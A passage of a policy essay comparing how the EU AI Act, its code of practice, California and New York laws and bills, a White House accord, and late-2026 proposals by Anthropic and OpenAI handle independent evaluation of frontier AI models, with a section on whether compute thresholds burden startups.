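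Most outside comment was hostile. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company, with no law or process. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked what factors officials were using. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had supported Trump's lighter approach to regulation, wrote that the action centralised control over advanced computing. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, called its policy "increasingly draconian and opaque".

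At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary to express concern. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, disputed the evidence after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable. He found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has a professional interest, but the administration didn't publish evidence that would let others check his claim.

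Hashim made the best case for some government role, arguing that a private company shouldn't decide alone who gets a model with abilities that matter to national security. That argument supports a law with stated thresholds more than it supports the June restrictions. It also applies to the developers' own decisions. In June OpenAI criticised a process in which officials approved its customers. In October it introduced its own process for approving routers, and it hasn't published its criteria either.

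### What Europe requires on evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). It doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is one of the grounds for a fine, so a company with $20 billion in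 annual turnover could owe up to $600 million for doing so.

The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, does more for outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must choose qualified independent evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or an early search found nobody suitable.

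After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's step-by-step reasoning where available. Researchers using ordinary accounts get none of this, and OpenAI's October rules ban them from extracting the reasoning.

The code also includes a protection similar to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

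These promises cover evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its published criteria. A journalist who tests GPT through a paid account without asking OpenAI isn't clearly covered. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) cites an investigation by two campaign groups, which found that OpenAI, Google and others had lobbied successfully for a weaker code. However, the weakening it describes concerned copyright and discrimination, and it doesn't say that outside evaluation was affected.

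### What American laws and the accord require

California and New York have laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their most advanced models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach and takes effect in January 2027.

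A developer whose outside evaluators did very little could still comply with SB 53 by disclosing that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and treats a separate one as its real policy. He expects less willing companies to find disclosure rules easy to game.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR and Apollo aren't on that list, so the law wouldn't clearly protect an OpenAI employee who took the same concern to an embedded evaluator. Two dismissed employees say they lost their jobs over that kind of contact.

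Legislators have also tried to regulate the evaluators. Illinois has taken up outside audits in SB 315. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding licensed body.

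Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also from 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out legally required audits, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. It would not have required any new audits. Both bills carried over to the 2026 session, where legislators could amend them, so any final version may differ.

Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page document lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump has called it "morally binding", but no law requires companies to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in evaluators since then, though both had promised to do so before they signed.

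A signatory that ignored the accord could still face a deception claim. The FTC has often acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it could try the same with a developer that advertised independent evaluation but didn't allow it. It would have to show that the advertising was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to their choices. That is easier to show for a promise about personal data than for one about an evaluator's right to publish.

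The terms compare as follows. California's two bills appear in their 2025 form.

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator | Access owed | Control over publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | API access or more, including source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | The developer, by published criteria for testing after release | Most capable version, its reasoning, and the version with fewest safeguards | Evaluator may publish; developer can normally delay by 30 business days at most | None for breaking the code itself, but a breach may be evidence that the developer broke the Act |
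| California SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | None | The developer, which must disclose outside evaluators' involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | None | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 (bill) | The developer, among licensed bodies | Whatever the certifying body requires | Not left to the evaluator alone; the state oversees licensed bodies | Loss of certification and its legal defence |
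| California AB 1405 (bill) | The developer, among enrolled auditors | None of its own | The audited company receives the report | Falls on auditors who break the rules |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |

### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and limits on the pace of development generally. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarised how they would work:

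- Developers would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous.
- Embedded evaluators would have the access of an employee, and would check whether the company follows its safety rules.
- A developer could not use a much more powerful new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
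- A regulator would set levels of ability that a model could not pass without specified safeguards.

Anthropic also announced it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Licensing would give the state a say in who counts as an evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework went further. It would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from seeking out a lenient one.

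If an agency assigned evaluators, they would have less reason to worry that criticizing a developer would keep them from being invited back. If the agency sent METR to Anthropic one year and to OpenAI the next, Anthropic couldn't punish METR for a harsh report by hiring someone else. The agency would need enough competent evaluators to assign, and few exist. It would also have to protect trade secrets, since the same people would move between competitors.

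Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This differs from SB 813's approach. thezvi agreed with him on both points but doubted that mandatory audits would have "teeth".

None of the five parts concerns resale. If Congress passed all of them, OpenAI would still decide alone which routers could offer GPT.

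Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future*. They want a limit on how far a superintelligence can exceed human abilities that developers would raise in steps. Before each increase, a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Companies would share standards so that careful ones wouldn't lose out to the rest.

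The proposal doesn't mention laws or action by the US government, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. It also doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the standards, according to UA.News. This is a serious gap because if competitors set the steps among themselves, instead of each obeying a law passed by Congress, they would be back in the dispute over antitrust waivers, and nobody outside the companies could make them keep their word.

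Others thought both plans asked for too little. Congressman Greg Casar said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Business Times reported that public concern and Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made some safety legislation more likely.

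### Do such rules favour large companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic of using regulation to burden its competitors. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

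He repeated the objection on 30 November. The leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported, so the proposed line is about 100 times lower. Computing also gets cheaper, which means that more companies would cross a fixed line each year. Sacks added that a startup which adapts an openly released model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", in a passage quoted by OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

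The cost argument is sound, but how many startups it applies to depends on the details of the draft. If audits and reports cost every developer $3 million a year, a startup with $15 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on them, while a developer with $30 billion would spend 0.01%.

The revenue and research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt the startups Sacks has in mind. If the October draft kept those thresholds, his objection mostly fails. If the draft used computing power alone, he has a good point, and Anthropic departed from its own published position. California and New York avoid the problem by setting the computing threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs and reserving their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue.

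Legislators can also protect companies that adapt someone else's model. The EU uses Sacks's disputed figure of 10²⁵ FLOPs, but under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, far more than a startup normally uses to adapt one.

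Nemitz, who criticises the industry from the opposite political direction, similarly suspected that OpenAI's calls for "auditing regimes" might create a barrier that only rich companies could get past. Yet he also reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, and that Altman had threatened to leave the EU over the AI Act. OpenAI would have had less reason to fight strict rules if it expected them to protect it from competitors. It may have wanted rules that were costly for newcomers but left it free to run its own business. A law that let each developer choose its own auditor would suit that aim better than one that let a regulator assign them.
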